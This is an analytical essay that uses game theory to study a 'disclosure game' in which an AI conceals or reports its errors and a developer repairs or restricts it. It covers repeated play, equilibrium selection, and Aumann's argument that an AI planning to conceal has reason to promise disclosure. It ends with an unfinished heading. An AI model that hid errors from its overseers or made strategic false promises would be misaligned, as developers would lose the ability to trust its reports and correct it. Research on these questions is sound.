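In the prisoner's dilemma version of the disclosure game, the AI gets 5 if it conceals and the developer repairs, and the developer gets 5 if it restricts an AI that discloses. A single round has only one equilibrium, Conceal/Restrict. Suppose the players repeat the game with no known last round, and each observes what the other did. Let δ be the discount factor, which can also stand for the probability of another round.

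Under grim trigger, the AI discloses and the developer repairs until one of them departs from this, after which the AI conceals and the developer restricts for ever. A player who keeps to it gets 4 in every round, worth

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + ... = 4/(1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 at once and 2 in every later round, worth 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both values by 1 − δ shows that keeping to grim trigger is at least as good when

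4 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + 2δ.

The right-hand side is 5 − 3δ, so the condition is δ ≥ 1/3. Carrying out the punishment is also a best response, since neither player can gain by disclosing or repairing alone once the other has given up. In any prisoner's dilemma, the discount factor must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation and P is the payoff from mutual defection. Skyrms's version, with payoffs of 4, 3 and 2, needs a discount factor of at least 1/2, so the 60% chance of another round is enough.

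Assuming that each player observes the other's action is generous when the action is concealment. Suppose the developer discovers a round of concealment only with probability d, and otherwise carries on as before. The AI's later rounds are then worth 2 each if the developer finds out and 4 each if not, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d). With a 50% chance of discovery, δ must be at least 1/2. With a 10% chance, it must be at least 0.83, and if the developer never finds out, no amount of patience will sustain disclosure.

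As in Skyrms's example, constant defection remains an equilibrium whatever the discount factor. Other equilibria are lopsided. In one, the AI conceals in every third round and discloses in the other two, the developer repairs throughout, and any departure leads to permanent concealment and restriction. The AI averages about 4.3 per round and the developer about 2.7. The developer knowingly tolerates the concealment because the alternative is 2 per round forever. At a discount factor of 0.8, neither player can gain by breaking the pattern.

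The folk theorem generalises this. If players are patient enough, they have an equilibrium that yields any combination of average payoffs they could produce by some pattern of play, provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. With three or more players, versions that also require credible punishments need a further technical condition. Here the AI can guarantee itself 2 by concealing, and the developer can guarantee itself 2 by restricting. The AI's average could therefore be anything from 2 to just under 4.5. It would approach 4.5 by concealing in almost half the rounds while the developer kept repairing.

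A claim about every equilibrium of a repeated game is therefore usually either weak or false. One exception is this prisoner's dilemma when both players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect throughout.

### Why "every equilibrium" is hard to check in a large game

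In *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, Gilboa and Zemel (1989) compared how the time needed to answer questions about Nash and correlated equilibria grows with the size of a game. Correlated equilibrium is a broader concept introduced by Robert Aumann. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only their own action, roughly as a traffic light does. Each player does best by following the recommendation if the others do.

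| Question | Nash | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an equilibrium that gives every player at least a stated payoff? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Is there only one equilibrium? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Is there an equilibrium that uses only actions from a stated list? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Is there an equilibrium that uses every action on a stated list? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
| Is there an equilibrium in which each player uses at least a stated number of actions? | NP-hard | Polynomial |
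| Is there an equilibrium in which each player uses at most a stated number of actions? | NP-hard | NP-hard |

"Polynomial" means that some algorithm answers the question in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. Nobody knows such an algorithm for an NP-hard question, and finding one would also give fast algorithms for a wide range of other problems that nobody has managed to solve quickly.

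Conitzer and Sandholm strengthened these results with a single construction. It turns any logical formula of a standard kind, with n true-or-false variables, into a symmetric two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium in which both players choose an action called f and get a tiny payoff. Each assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula adds another equilibrium, in which both players randomise evenly over the n choices in that assignment and get n − 1 each. An assignment that violates a clause of the formula does not add an equilibrium, because a player could get n by switching to an action corresponding to that clause. The game has no other equilibria, so finding out whether it has a second one amounts to finding out whether any assignment satisfies the formula, which is the best-known NP-complete problem (an NP-hard problem for which a proposed solution is quick to verify).

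Several consequences follow, even for symmetric two-player games. It is NP-complete to decide whether a player uses a particular action in some equilibrium, or whether some equilibrium exists in which the player never uses it. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the solutions of the formula. Unless all NP problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee a payoff within a fixed fraction of the best equilibrium's, because the gap between n − 1 and the tiny payoff can be arbitrarily large.

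In a large two-player game, an incentive claim about some equilibrium is generally easier to verify than one about every equilibrium. To show that an AI conceals in some equilibrium, it is enough to name the supports, and anyone can then check the claim with a linear program. There is no known way to give a short proof, for all games, that the AI conceals in no equilibrium. Finding one equilibrium without concealment, or even a thousand, does not prove it. An analyst who has run only a solver that returns such examples should report what it found and how it searched, and should not write "in equilibrium, the AI discloses" as if there were only one equilibrium.

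These are worst-case results, so a large game may still be tractable. Conitzer and Sandholm note that algorithms that guess supports are often quite fast in practice. Another option is to analyse correlated equilibria, which include every Nash equilibrium and are defined by linear conditions. A linear program can therefore find the highest probability of concealment in any correlated equilibrium. If this probability is zero, the AI does not conceal in any Nash equilibrium. If it is positive, the AI may or may not conceal in a Nash equilibrium, because the correlated equilibrium with that probability may not be a Nash equilibrium.

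The same method bounds payoffs. In the disclosure game, the AI gets between 2 and 4 in every correlated equilibrium, and 2 and 4 are also its lowest and highest payoffs in the Nash equilibria.

### Conclusions that need no selection

Dominance gives the firmest conclusions, since a dominant action is best whatever the others do. More can be concluded if the players are rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on. Each player can then rule out any action of another player that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do, and this may rule out further actions. Theorists call the actions that remain "rationalizable". Van Damme shows that if a theory of rational play recommends a set of actions, the set must contain only rationalizable actions for the players to have no reason to depart from the recommendation.

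In the disclosure game with the developer's payoff from Disclose/Repair cut to 2, Restrict was dominant for the developer, but an AI that thought repair 90% likely would still disclose. Rationalizability rules out that belief because it assumes that the AI knows the developer's payoffs and believes the developer is rational. In the original game, rationalizability rules out nothing, and two rational players can even reach Disclose/Restrict if the AI expects repair and the developer expects concealment.

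Stronger conclusions are possible when a game has strategic complements, meaning each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it. Such a game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) proves that these equilibria also bound the correlated equilibria and the rationalizable strategies. Players who adapt to one another over time, whether by best-responding to recent play or by Bayesian learning, eventually stay within the same bounds. The bounds move in a predictable direction when certain features of the game change.

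The disclosure game has strategic complements, because the AI gains more by disclosing when repair is more likely, and the developer gains more by repairing when disclosure is more likely. But because each player has only two actions, the bounds cover everything the players could do. The bounds are more useful in a graded version, where the AI chooses what share of its errors to report and the developer chooses what share of the system's work to leave unrestricted. Each player's target share is 20% if the other's share is 30% or less, 80% if it is 70% or more, and rises in a straight line in between. A player's payoff falls with the square of the distance between its share and its target.

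There are three equilibria, in which both shares are 20%, 50% or 80%. Without choosing between them, an analyst can conclude that the AI reports at least a fifth of its errors and hides at least a fifth. Now add a reward for honesty that raises the AI's target by 10 percentage points at every level of trust:

| Share of errors the AI reports | Lowest equilibrium | Middle equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
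|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reward | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| With the reward | 30% | 42% | 90% |

The reward raises the lowest and highest equilibria, as the theorem requires, but lowers the middle one. With the reward, the AI needs less trust from the developer to justify a given level of reporting, so the two players' expectations balance at a lower middle point. The analyst can therefore conclude that the reward raises the minimum and maximum honesty possible in equilibrium, but not that the AI will become more honest. If the players were at 80% and the change unsettled them enough that they ended up in the lowest equilibrium, reporting would fall to 30%.

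### Reporting a belief threshold

When the bounds are too wide to be informative, an analyst can report a belief threshold instead. In the disclosure game, for example, the AI should conceal if it thinks the probability of repair is below 2/3. This threshold depends only on the AI's payoffs, so the analyst can calculate it without assuming that the players are in a particular equilibrium, or in any equilibrium.

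A threshold can also support conclusions when the payoffs are somewhat uncertain. If the AI's payoff from concealing while the developer repairs is anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, instead of exactly 3, the threshold lies between 57% and 80%. Whatever the payoff within that range, the AI should conceal if it thinks repair is less than 57% likely and disclose if it thinks repair is more than 80% likely. Between the two figures, the answer depends on the exact payoff, which the analyst has not determined. Stating the claim this way also helps identify evidence that could settle it, such as how often developers have restricted systems of the same kind.

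A threshold does not specify what a player believes. In equilibrium, the belief follows from the assumption that each player correctly expects what the other will do. An analyst who drops that assumption needs another source for the belief.

### DiGiovanni's case against assuming equilibrium

Some researchers think the assumption should be dropped for bargaining between advanced AIs. Anthony DiGiovanni argues for this in *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a 2026 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research institute concerned with worst-case outcomes from AI. DiGiovanni considers two AIs, Alice and Bob, with competing claims to some resource. Before they bargain, each commits to a program that can take account of the other's program when it makes demands. If the demands are incompatible, the result may be a damaging conflict.

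Two capable AIs may fail to find compatible demands even though their commitments are fully credible and can be conditional. Bob could inspect Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can anticipate this and include a clause that demands more if Bob has looked, because someone who looks first probably means to accommodate what he finds. Bob could instead commit, without looking, to a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with hers. Alice would then have reason to demand more of any program with that feature. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and leave the feature out, accepting some risk of conflict.

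For example, suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, each demand either 40% or 60% of the resource, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. In each of the two pure equilibria, one AI demands 60% and the other 40%. Bob is certain to get 40% if he demands 40%. If he demands 60%, he gets it if Alice demands 40% and gets nothing if she demands 60%, so he should demand 60% if he thinks the chance that she demands 40% is above 2/3. If both AIs put that chance at 70% for the other, both demand 60% and get nothing. Each acted rationally on its own belief, but their demands are not an equilibrium. Bob could have avoided the conflict by demanding 40%, which would have limited him to that share, or by learning Alice's demand before choosing his own, which might have led her to demand more.

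Predicting a Nash equilibrium assumes that the players know enough about each other's strategies to best-respond to them. The central step in DiGiovanni's argument is that, in this kind of bargaining, an AI can have an incentive not to acquire that knowledge before it commits, because acquiring it could put the AI in a worse equilibrium for itself. DiGiovanni knows of no standard justification for equilibrium that explicitly acknowledges this incentive. Bayesian Nash equilibrium does not solve the problem, because it allows players to be uncertain about each other's private information but still assumes that each best-responds to the other's actual strategy.

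One reply is that capable agents should have accurate beliefs about each other, based on past behaviour and careful reasoning, even if they never see each other's programs. Formal results partly support this. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players in a repeated game come to play approximately an equilibrium of that game if their initial beliefs give some probability to everything that may actually happen. DiGiovanni answers that Alice's beliefs must be about what Bob will do in this particular negotiation, which the data don't settle. Bob based his earlier decisions on beliefs he has since revised, and he may have made those decisions when the stakes were lower or when some authority was ready to enforce agreements, so it is unclear how Alice should extrapolate from them.

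The answer is persuasive for a single high-stakes negotiation, which offers few of the repeated trials the theorem needs. It is less persuasive elsewhere, because DiGiovanni's model has only two agents interacting at a time and leaves out reputation, one of the main ways agents might learn what to expect of each other. A developer and many copies of an AI that deal with each other every day are much better placed to learn this. But the first deployment of a far more capable system, which might have new reasons to conceal, would be more like Alice and Bob's negotiation.

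The other main reply is that rational agents reason alike, so each can predict the rest by considering what it would do itself. This is close to Nash's own rationale, which starts from the premise that a rational prediction should be unique. Van Damme quotes this premise and observes that games with several equilibria pose a serious problem for it, because the argument works only if the theory selects one equilibrium in each game. DiGiovanni objects that agents can avoid every clear failure of rationality and still reason differently. There may be several clusters of similar agents, with agents able to predict others in their own cluster but not those outside it. Even two AIs with the same decision theory could model the situation differently or attend to different evidence. The reply is therefore strongest when the players are near-copies of one another, which an AI and its human developer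 are not.

DiGiovanni also rejects the suggestion that observed behaviour generally fits equilibrium, since people routinely depart from it even in simple games.

DiGiovanni recommends that, instead of assuming equilibrium, analysts treat each AI as an individual making a decision under uncertainty, including uncertainty about the other agents' choices. Analysts then ask which beliefs the AIs could plausibly hold, and why. For example, a strategy may have features that make it stand out, or selection pressures may favour certain beliefs. Some conclusions in the equilibrium tradition already meet this standard, including belief thresholds, dominance and Milgrom and Roberts's bounds on rationalizable strategies. But a claim that something holds in every Nash equilibrium does not meet it, because the players may not be in one.

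The method has a weakness, which DiGiovanni partly concedes by calling the task hard. In the disclosure game, each of the AI's actions is justified under some belief, so an analyst who can choose the belief can reach either conclusion, just as if they could choose the equilibrium. A claim that the AI will conceal because it thinks repair is only 50% likely is therefore no stronger than the evidence that the AI holds that belief.

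## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

An analyst who has no evidence about the players' beliefs can still choose between equilibria with a rule that uses only the payoffs. The two best-known such rules select different equilibria in the disclosure game.

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in the first than in the second. Both players get 4 from Disclose/Repair and 2 from Conceal/Restrict, so Disclose/Repair is payoff-dominant. An analyst who selects equilibria by payoff dominance will conclude that the AI has no incentive to conceal.

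Risk dominance instead depends on what each player would lose by deviating alone. In a 2×2 game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses.

| Equilibrium | AI's loss | Developer's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose/Repair | 4 − 3 = 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Conceal/Restrict | 2 − 0 = 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 |

Conceal/Restrict is therefore risk-dominant, and under this rule the AI does have an incentive to conceal.

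Van Damme gives an equivalent test that uses belief thresholds, which may seem less arbitrary than multiplying the losses. Disclose/Repair is risk-dominant if the AI's threshold for disclosing and the developer's threshold for repairing add up to less than 1, and Conceal/Restrict is risk-dominant if they add up to more. Both thresholds are 2/3 here, so they add up to 4/3 and Conceal/Restrict is risk-dominant.

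In a symmetric game there is an even simpler test, which is to ask which action is best against an opponent who is equally likely to do either thing. Write a for a player's payoff at Disclose/Repair, d for the payoff at Conceal/Restrict, b for disclosing to a developer who restricts, and c for concealing from a developer who repairs. Both players lose a − c by leaving Disclose/Repair and d − b by leaving Conceal/Restrict, so comparing the products amounts to comparing these two numbers. And a − c is larger than d − b exactly when

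(a + b)/2 > (c + d)/2.

The left-hand side is the expected payoff from disclosing against an opponent who is equally likely to disclose or conceal, and the right-hand side is the expected payoff from concealing against the same opponent. In the disclosure game, these payoffs are 2 and 2.5.

The 50:50 test can mislead when the players' payoffs differ. Suppose the developer's payoff from Disclose/Repair rises from 4 to 9, perhaps because the system has become much more valuable. The developer's loss from leaving that equilibrium is now 6. The product of the two players' losses is 6 for Disclose/Repair and 4 for the other equilibrium, so Disclose/Repair is risk-dominant. The AI's payoffs haven't changed, and concealing is still its best action against a developer who is equally likely to choose either action. If a claim about the AI's incentive relies on risk dominance, it therefore depends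 on the developer's payoffs as well as the AI's.

### Safe equilibria that are not risk-dominant

A common error is to call an equilibrium risk-dominant because its actions are safe, without doing the calculation. Concealing is the AI's safe action in that it never yields less than 2, whereas disclosing can yield 0. If each player's safe action instead yielded 2 whatever the other did, the payoffs would be 4, 0, 2 and 2. Concealing would be as safe as before, but each player would lose 2 by leaving either equilibrium, so the two equilibria would tie. If the safe action always yielded 1, the products of the players' losses would be 9 for Disclose/Repair and 1 for Conceal/Restrict, so the risk-dominant equilibrium would be the one with the riskier actions.

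Conceal/Restrict is risk-dominant only if x, the AI's payoff when it conceals and the developer repairs, is above 2. This assumes that the developer's payoff from restricting a disclosing AI changes to match. An analyst can therefore identify the risk-dominant equilibrium without knowing x exactly if they are confident that it lies between 2.5 and 3.5, but not if they think it could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5.

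### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten combined the two criteria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). They wanted a procedure that would select a single equilibrium in any finite game from its mathematical structure alone, whatever the context. For 2×2 games with two strict equilibria, they derived risk dominance from four conditions, which van Damme sets out:

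1. Either one equilibrium dominates the other, or they tie.
2. They tie if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria.
3. Two games with the same best responses get the same verdict.
4. If an equilibrium dominates or ties, and one player's payoff from it rises while all other payoffs stay the same, it dominates.

Payoff dominance violates the third condition. To see this, subtract 3 from the AI's payoff whenever the developer repairs, and subtract 3 from the developer's payoff whenever the AI discloses:

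| | Developer repairs | Developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AI discloses | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| AI conceals | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can avoid the deduction by changing its own action, so the gains and losses from switching are the same as before. The AI still gains 1 by disclosing to a developer who repairs and 2 by concealing from one who restricts. But both players now do better at Conceal/Restrict, which makes it the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Payoff dominance therefore needs a justification other than the players' individual incentives.

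Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, so their theory selects Disclose/Repair in the original game. They argued that rational players can rely on collective rationality, meaning that if both see that an equilibrium is better for both, each can count on the other to play it. Van Damme finds their arguments less than compelling and notes that they admitted this in a postscript.

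A related defence draws on Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to choose the better equilibrium, and since both know this, they can choose it without talking. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality instead of explaining it. In their example, a bet wins $10,000 if a particular other person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting is payoff-dominant, but it is sensible only for someone at least 90% sure that the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to the other person first.

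### The tracing procedure

For games larger than 2×2, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance using a model in which players know that one of two equilibria is the solution but don't know which. The model has two stages, and the disclosure game is small enough to work through both.

The players first form preliminary expectations. The AI supposes that the developer already knows the solution. If the AI assigns probability z to that solution being Disclose/Repair, it would disclose when z is above 2/3. The developer doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so it expects the AI to disclose with probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, the AI expects repair with probability 1/3.

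The tracing procedure then turns these expectations into an equilibrium. Each player maximises a weighted average of its payoff against its preliminary expectation and its payoff against the other player's current plan. The weight on the current plan, t, rises from 0 to 1. When t is 0, the AI expects 4/3 from disclosing and 7/3 from concealing, so it plans to conceal, and the developer plans to restrict. As t rises, each player's plan gives the other more reason to keep its own, and the procedure ends at Conceal/Restrict. In 2×2 games, this method always selects the same equilibrium as the product of losses.

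When the initial plans conflict, the player with the weaker reason for its plan switches first, and the players end at the equilibrium that fits the other's plan. Suppose the AI initially thinks repair is 80% likely, while the developer thinks disclosure is only 50% likely. The AI then plans to disclose and the developer plans to restrict. As t rises, the AI gives more weight to the planned restriction, and the developer gives more weight to the planned disclosure. The AI would switch to concealing at t = 1/6, before the developer would switch to repairing at t = 1/3, so they end at Conceal/Restrict. If the initial beliefs were 95% and 60% instead, the developer would switch at t = 1/6, before the AI would at about t = 0.30, and they would end at Disclose/Repair.

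The procedure describes precisely how expectations might settle, but it assumes that a developer initially regards every value of z as equally likely. The game does not justify this assumption, and a developer with records of how similar systems behaved would not start from it.

### Harsanyi's change of mind

In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) replaced the 1988 theory with one that measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy. The new theory uses these measurements to estimate a theoretical probability for every Nash equilibrium and selects the most probable one. According to Van Damme, Harsanyi departed from the earlier theory by comparing all the equilibria at once instead of in pairs, and by no longer comparing their payoffs.

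*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) quotes Harsanyi's explanation that "further reflection" on Robert Aumann's arguments had convinced him to use only risk dominance. That criterion selects Conceal/Restrict in the disclosure game, which reverses the conclusion of the 1988 theory that Harsanyi co-wrote about whether the AI has an incentive to conceal. A writer who appeals to "Harsanyi's theory" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the 1988 version or the later one.

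### Aumann's objection

Aumann's argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) concerns a game in which two players each choose A or B. They get 7 each if both choose A and 9 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both choosing B is payoff-dominant, and both choosing A is risk-dominant.

Suppose the players agree beforehand to choose B. A player who intends to keep the agreement wants the other to choose B, because the player then gets 9 instead of 0. But a player who secretly intends to choose A also wants the other to choose B, because the player then gets 8 instead of 7. Either kind of player would therefore make the agreement. Aumann concluded that it conveys no information about what the players will do and is not self-enforcing, even though both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium.

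The disclosure game has the same feature. The AI prefers repair to restriction whether it discloses (4 against 0) or conceals (3 against 2). An AI that intends to hide its errors therefore has a reason to promise disclosure, just as an honest one does, if the promise might persuade the developer to repair. The developer's promises have the same weakness. A developer that intends to restrict the AI gets 3 if the AI discloses and 2 if it conceals, so it would like to promise repair and then use the AI's reports against it.

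This depends on the concealing AI's payoffs, which are easy to overlook. If a concealing AI got 2 whatever the developer did, it would gain nothing by lying. If it got 1 when the developer repaired, it would want the developer to expect concealment, and a promise to disclose would be evidence of honesty. A small change in what a concealing AI gains from being trusted can therefore determine whether its statements are informative.

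Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would help anyway. One reason is that a promise to disclose is what they call self-committing, meaning that the AI does best by keeping the promise if the developer believes it and plans to repair. An AI that expects to be believed therefore has no reason to lie. Aumann's reasoning is equally consistent, since an AI that expects disbelief will conceal regardless of what it promised. As Charness observes, it all depends on beliefs and credibility, so the problem of multiple equilibria remains even with talk.

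Farrell had also suggested that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their actions before their messages, but less clearly so if they send their messages before deciding what to do.

### Experiments with promises

Two sets of experiments tested Aumann's argument. Charness recruited 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students, who played ten rounds with changing partners. In the main treatment, one player in each pair sent a written message stating their intended action before both players chose. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 people in Manchester play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half the sessions, both players simultaneously announced their intentions by computer before choosing.

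All six games below have a payoff-dominant equilibrium in which both players take a risky action and a risk-dominant one in which both take a cautious action. The last column counts only pairs in which every message promised the risky action.

| Game | Both cautious | Cautious against risky | Risky against cautious | Both risky | Belief threshold for the risky action | Both took the risky action |
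|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charness 1 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 67% | 100 of 112 (89%) |
| Charness 2 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 86% | 105 of 114 (92%) |
| Charness 3 | 70 | 80 | 0 | 90 | 88% | 77 of 89 (87%) |
| Clark I | 800 | 800 | 0 | 1000 | 80% | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| Clark II | 700 | 900 | 0 | 1000 | 88% | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| Clark III | 900 | 700 | 0 | 1000 | 75% | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Aumann's objection applies to all three of Charness's games, because a player who plays safe gets 80 if the other takes the risk and only 70 if not. Yet with messages, pairs reached the better equilibrium 86% of the time over all rounds, compared with between 13% and 21% in the same games without messages. Charness's first game is especially relevant to the disclosure game because its deviation losses, 10 and 20, are in the same proportion as the disclosure game's 1 and 2.

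Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of message to check whether senders felt bound by what they had written. Senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 12% of those who promised cooperated, and receivers seldom believed them. So people were willing to break a written promise when doing so earned them more whatever the other player did.

The Manchester results are much more favourable to Aumann. In Game I, a cautious player gets 800 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to mislead them. Players nearly always kept agreements to take the risky action. In Game II, where a cautious player gains from misleading the other, players usually broke these agreements. Talk raised the share of pairs reaching the better equilibrium from 2% to 70% in Game I, but only from 5.5% to 18.5% in Game II. It also raised mismatches in Game II from 27% to 47%, because some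 players believed promises that others broke.

Game II also has a higher belief threshold than Game I, so greater risk could explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between the two games when players sent no messages, and the threshold had little effect on Charness's results.

Game III shows that credible talk need not lead to the better equilibrium. In this game, a cautious player prefers the other to be cautious too, so nobody gains by falsely promising to take the risk. But only about half of the announcements promised the risky action, and most pairs ended in the cautious equilibrium. Clark and colleagues suggest that the cautious equilibrium's payoff of 900 was too close to the better one's 1000 to make the attempt worthwhile.

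The results from Charness's third game and Clark's Game II are the hardest to reconcile. Both games have a belief threshold of 7/8, and in both a cautious player gains from misleading the other. Yet both players took the risky action after 87% of promises in Charness's experiment in Barcelona and after 25% of mutual promises in Clark's in Manchester. The payoffs alone do not seem to explain this gap. The form of communication may explain it, since one player wrote a message in Barcelona while both typed announcements in Manchester, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

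Charness also tested Farrell's suggestion about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the message. *Pre-Play Communications And Credibility* (Charness, 1998), an earlier version of the study, reports that results in this treatment were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. In standard theory the order should not matter, because the receiver sees only the message either way. Zultan (2013) tries to explain the effect by modelling the sender as two selves, one that acts and one that sends the message.

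The timing result matters for the disclosure game. If training has already settled whether an AI reports its errors, an AI that promises to report them is like a sender who has already acted. A developer who announces a policy of repair before deciding what to do with a particular report is closer to the sender in Charness's main treatment, in which promises worked. These results are about people, so they are weak evidence about AI systems, but they suggest that a developer should not treat its own assurances and the AI's as equivalent.

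A developer can also look at what the AI has done before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with observation of a player's action in the previous round, using a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game of chicken. Messages were more effective in games where players had reason to believe them, and observation was more effective in the others. By Aumann's argument, players in the disclosure game have no reason to believe messages, so an AI's record of reporting should be more useful to the developer than its promises.

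### Games where the criteria give no answer

Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium when players prefer different ones. In the battle of the sexes, one partner gets 2 and the other gets 1 if they go out together, depending on whose favourite event they attend, and both get 0 if they go to different events. Risk dominance doesn't help either, because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 2 at both pure equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten's theory has to treat the players alike, so it selects the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their own favourite event with probability 2/3. They end up at different events in 5/9 of cases and get 2/3 on average, less than the 1 each would get at the pure equilibrium they like less. Two AIs that can each demand 40% or 60% of a resource face a similar tie, with a product of losses of 800 at both pure equilibria if payoffs are percentages.

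Risk dominance may still select an equilibrium if the game isn't symmetric. When the AI's payoff from Conceal/Restrict rises to 5, the players prefer different equilibria, but Conceal/Restrict is risk dominant because the product of the players' losses from deviating is 10 there and 1 at Disclose/Repair.

With three or more equilibria, pairwise comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose two players each choose one of three reporting protocols, with these payoffs for the player who chooses the row (the game is symmetric):

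| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Whenever both players choose the same protocol, they are in a strict equilibrium and each gets 3, so payoff dominance selects none of these equilibria. Between A and B, a player loses 3 by switching from A to B when the other chooses A, but only 1 by switching from B to A when the other chooses B. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 9 for A and 1 for B, so A risk-dominates B. By the same calculation, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. In such cases, Harsanyi and Selten apply the tracing procedure to the average of the remaining candidates. Here, that average has each player choose each protocol with probability 1/3, which is already an equilibrium but gives each player only 5/3.

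The criterion of p-dominance avoids the circle. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best response whenever they assign probability at least p to the others playing their parts. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced the idea to study players who lack common knowledge, and it applies to games with many actions. In the disclosure game, Conceal/Restrict is p-dominant for any p of at least 1/3, and Disclose/Repair for any p of at least 2/3. In the protocol game, all three pure equilibria require a p of at least 3/4, so the criterion doesn't select one of them, but it shows how confident the players would have to be that the others will play their parts.

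### Games with more than two players

Payoff dominance becomes harder to defend when some players can make a separate agreement. Van Damme gives a three-player example, recast here with an AI, a developer and a regulator. If the regulator bans a system, all three get 1. If the regulator permits it, the AI and the developer each choose between a careful policy and a reckless one. All three players get 2 if both are careful. If both are reckless, the AI and the developer get 3 each and the regulator gets 0. If they choose differently, everyone gets 0.

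Permission followed by care is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and all three players prefer it to a ban. But once the regulator has given permission, the AI and the developer would both gain by switching together to the reckless policy. Selecting the payoff-dominant equilibrium assumes that players who can all gain by acting together will do so. Under that assumption, the AI and the developer will make the switch, so the regulator should ban the system.

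Risk dominance has a different problem in games with more than two players, because it can be extended to them in several ways. Van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection rules in stag hunts and find that all four agree with two players but generally differ with more.

Take three AI systems that work on the same software. A system that discloses its errors gets 1 if all three disclose and 0 otherwise, because the software can be repaired only with complete information. A system that conceals gets 0.35 whatever the others do. All disclosing and all concealing are both strict equilibria, and payoff dominance selects disclosure. Under the other rules, a system should disclose if the chance that both of the others disclose is above 0.35, but each rule derives that chance from a different belief:

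| Rule | Belief about the other two systems | Chance that both disclose | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Güth's deviation stability | They act alike, and are equally likely to disclose or conceal | 0.50 | Disclose |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | Each discloses independently with probability 0.65 | 0.42 | Disclose |
| Slight uncertainty about payoffs | None, one or both disclose, with equal probability | 0.33 | Conceal |
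| Güth and Kalkofen's resistance dominance | Each discloses independently with probability 0.5 | 0.25 | Conceal |

The 0.65 comes from the first stage of Harsanyi and Selten's model. A system that thinks the others will either both disclose or both conceal will disclose if it thinks the probability that both disclose is above 0.35. If every probability is equally likely, it discloses 65% of the time. The chance that both of the others disclose is then 0.65 squared. For a general concealment payoff x, the rule selects disclosure when (1 − x)² is greater than x, or when x is below about 0.38. The cut-offs for the other rules are the chances in the table, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

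Van Damme and Carlsson trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how far the other players' beliefs and actions are correlated. These assumptions don't matter with two players, because each has only one other player to predict. They find it counterintuitive that Güth's cut-off stays at 1/2 however many players there are, since disclosure by everyone becomes harder to achieve as the group grows. Under the other three rules, the cut-off falls as players are added, but at very different rates. With ten systems, it is about 0.18 for Harsanyi and Selten's rule, 0.1 under slight payoff uncertainty and 0.002 for resistance dominance. For any concealment payoff between 0.002 and 0.5, at least one of the four rules would then select disclosure and at least one would select concealment.

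## How slight uncertainty about payoffs selects an equilibrium

Payoff dominance and risk dominance are rules that an analyst applies to a game from outside. Risk dominance can also be justified by the players' own reasoning, once we drop the assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge. Under that assumption, which the disclosure game has used so far, each player knows the payoffs exactly, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, replaced it with a global game, in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player sees them with a small private error. They proved that in 2×2 games, as the errors shrink towards zero, repeated elimination of dominated strategies leaves each player with their action in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

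### The disclosure game with an uncertain cost

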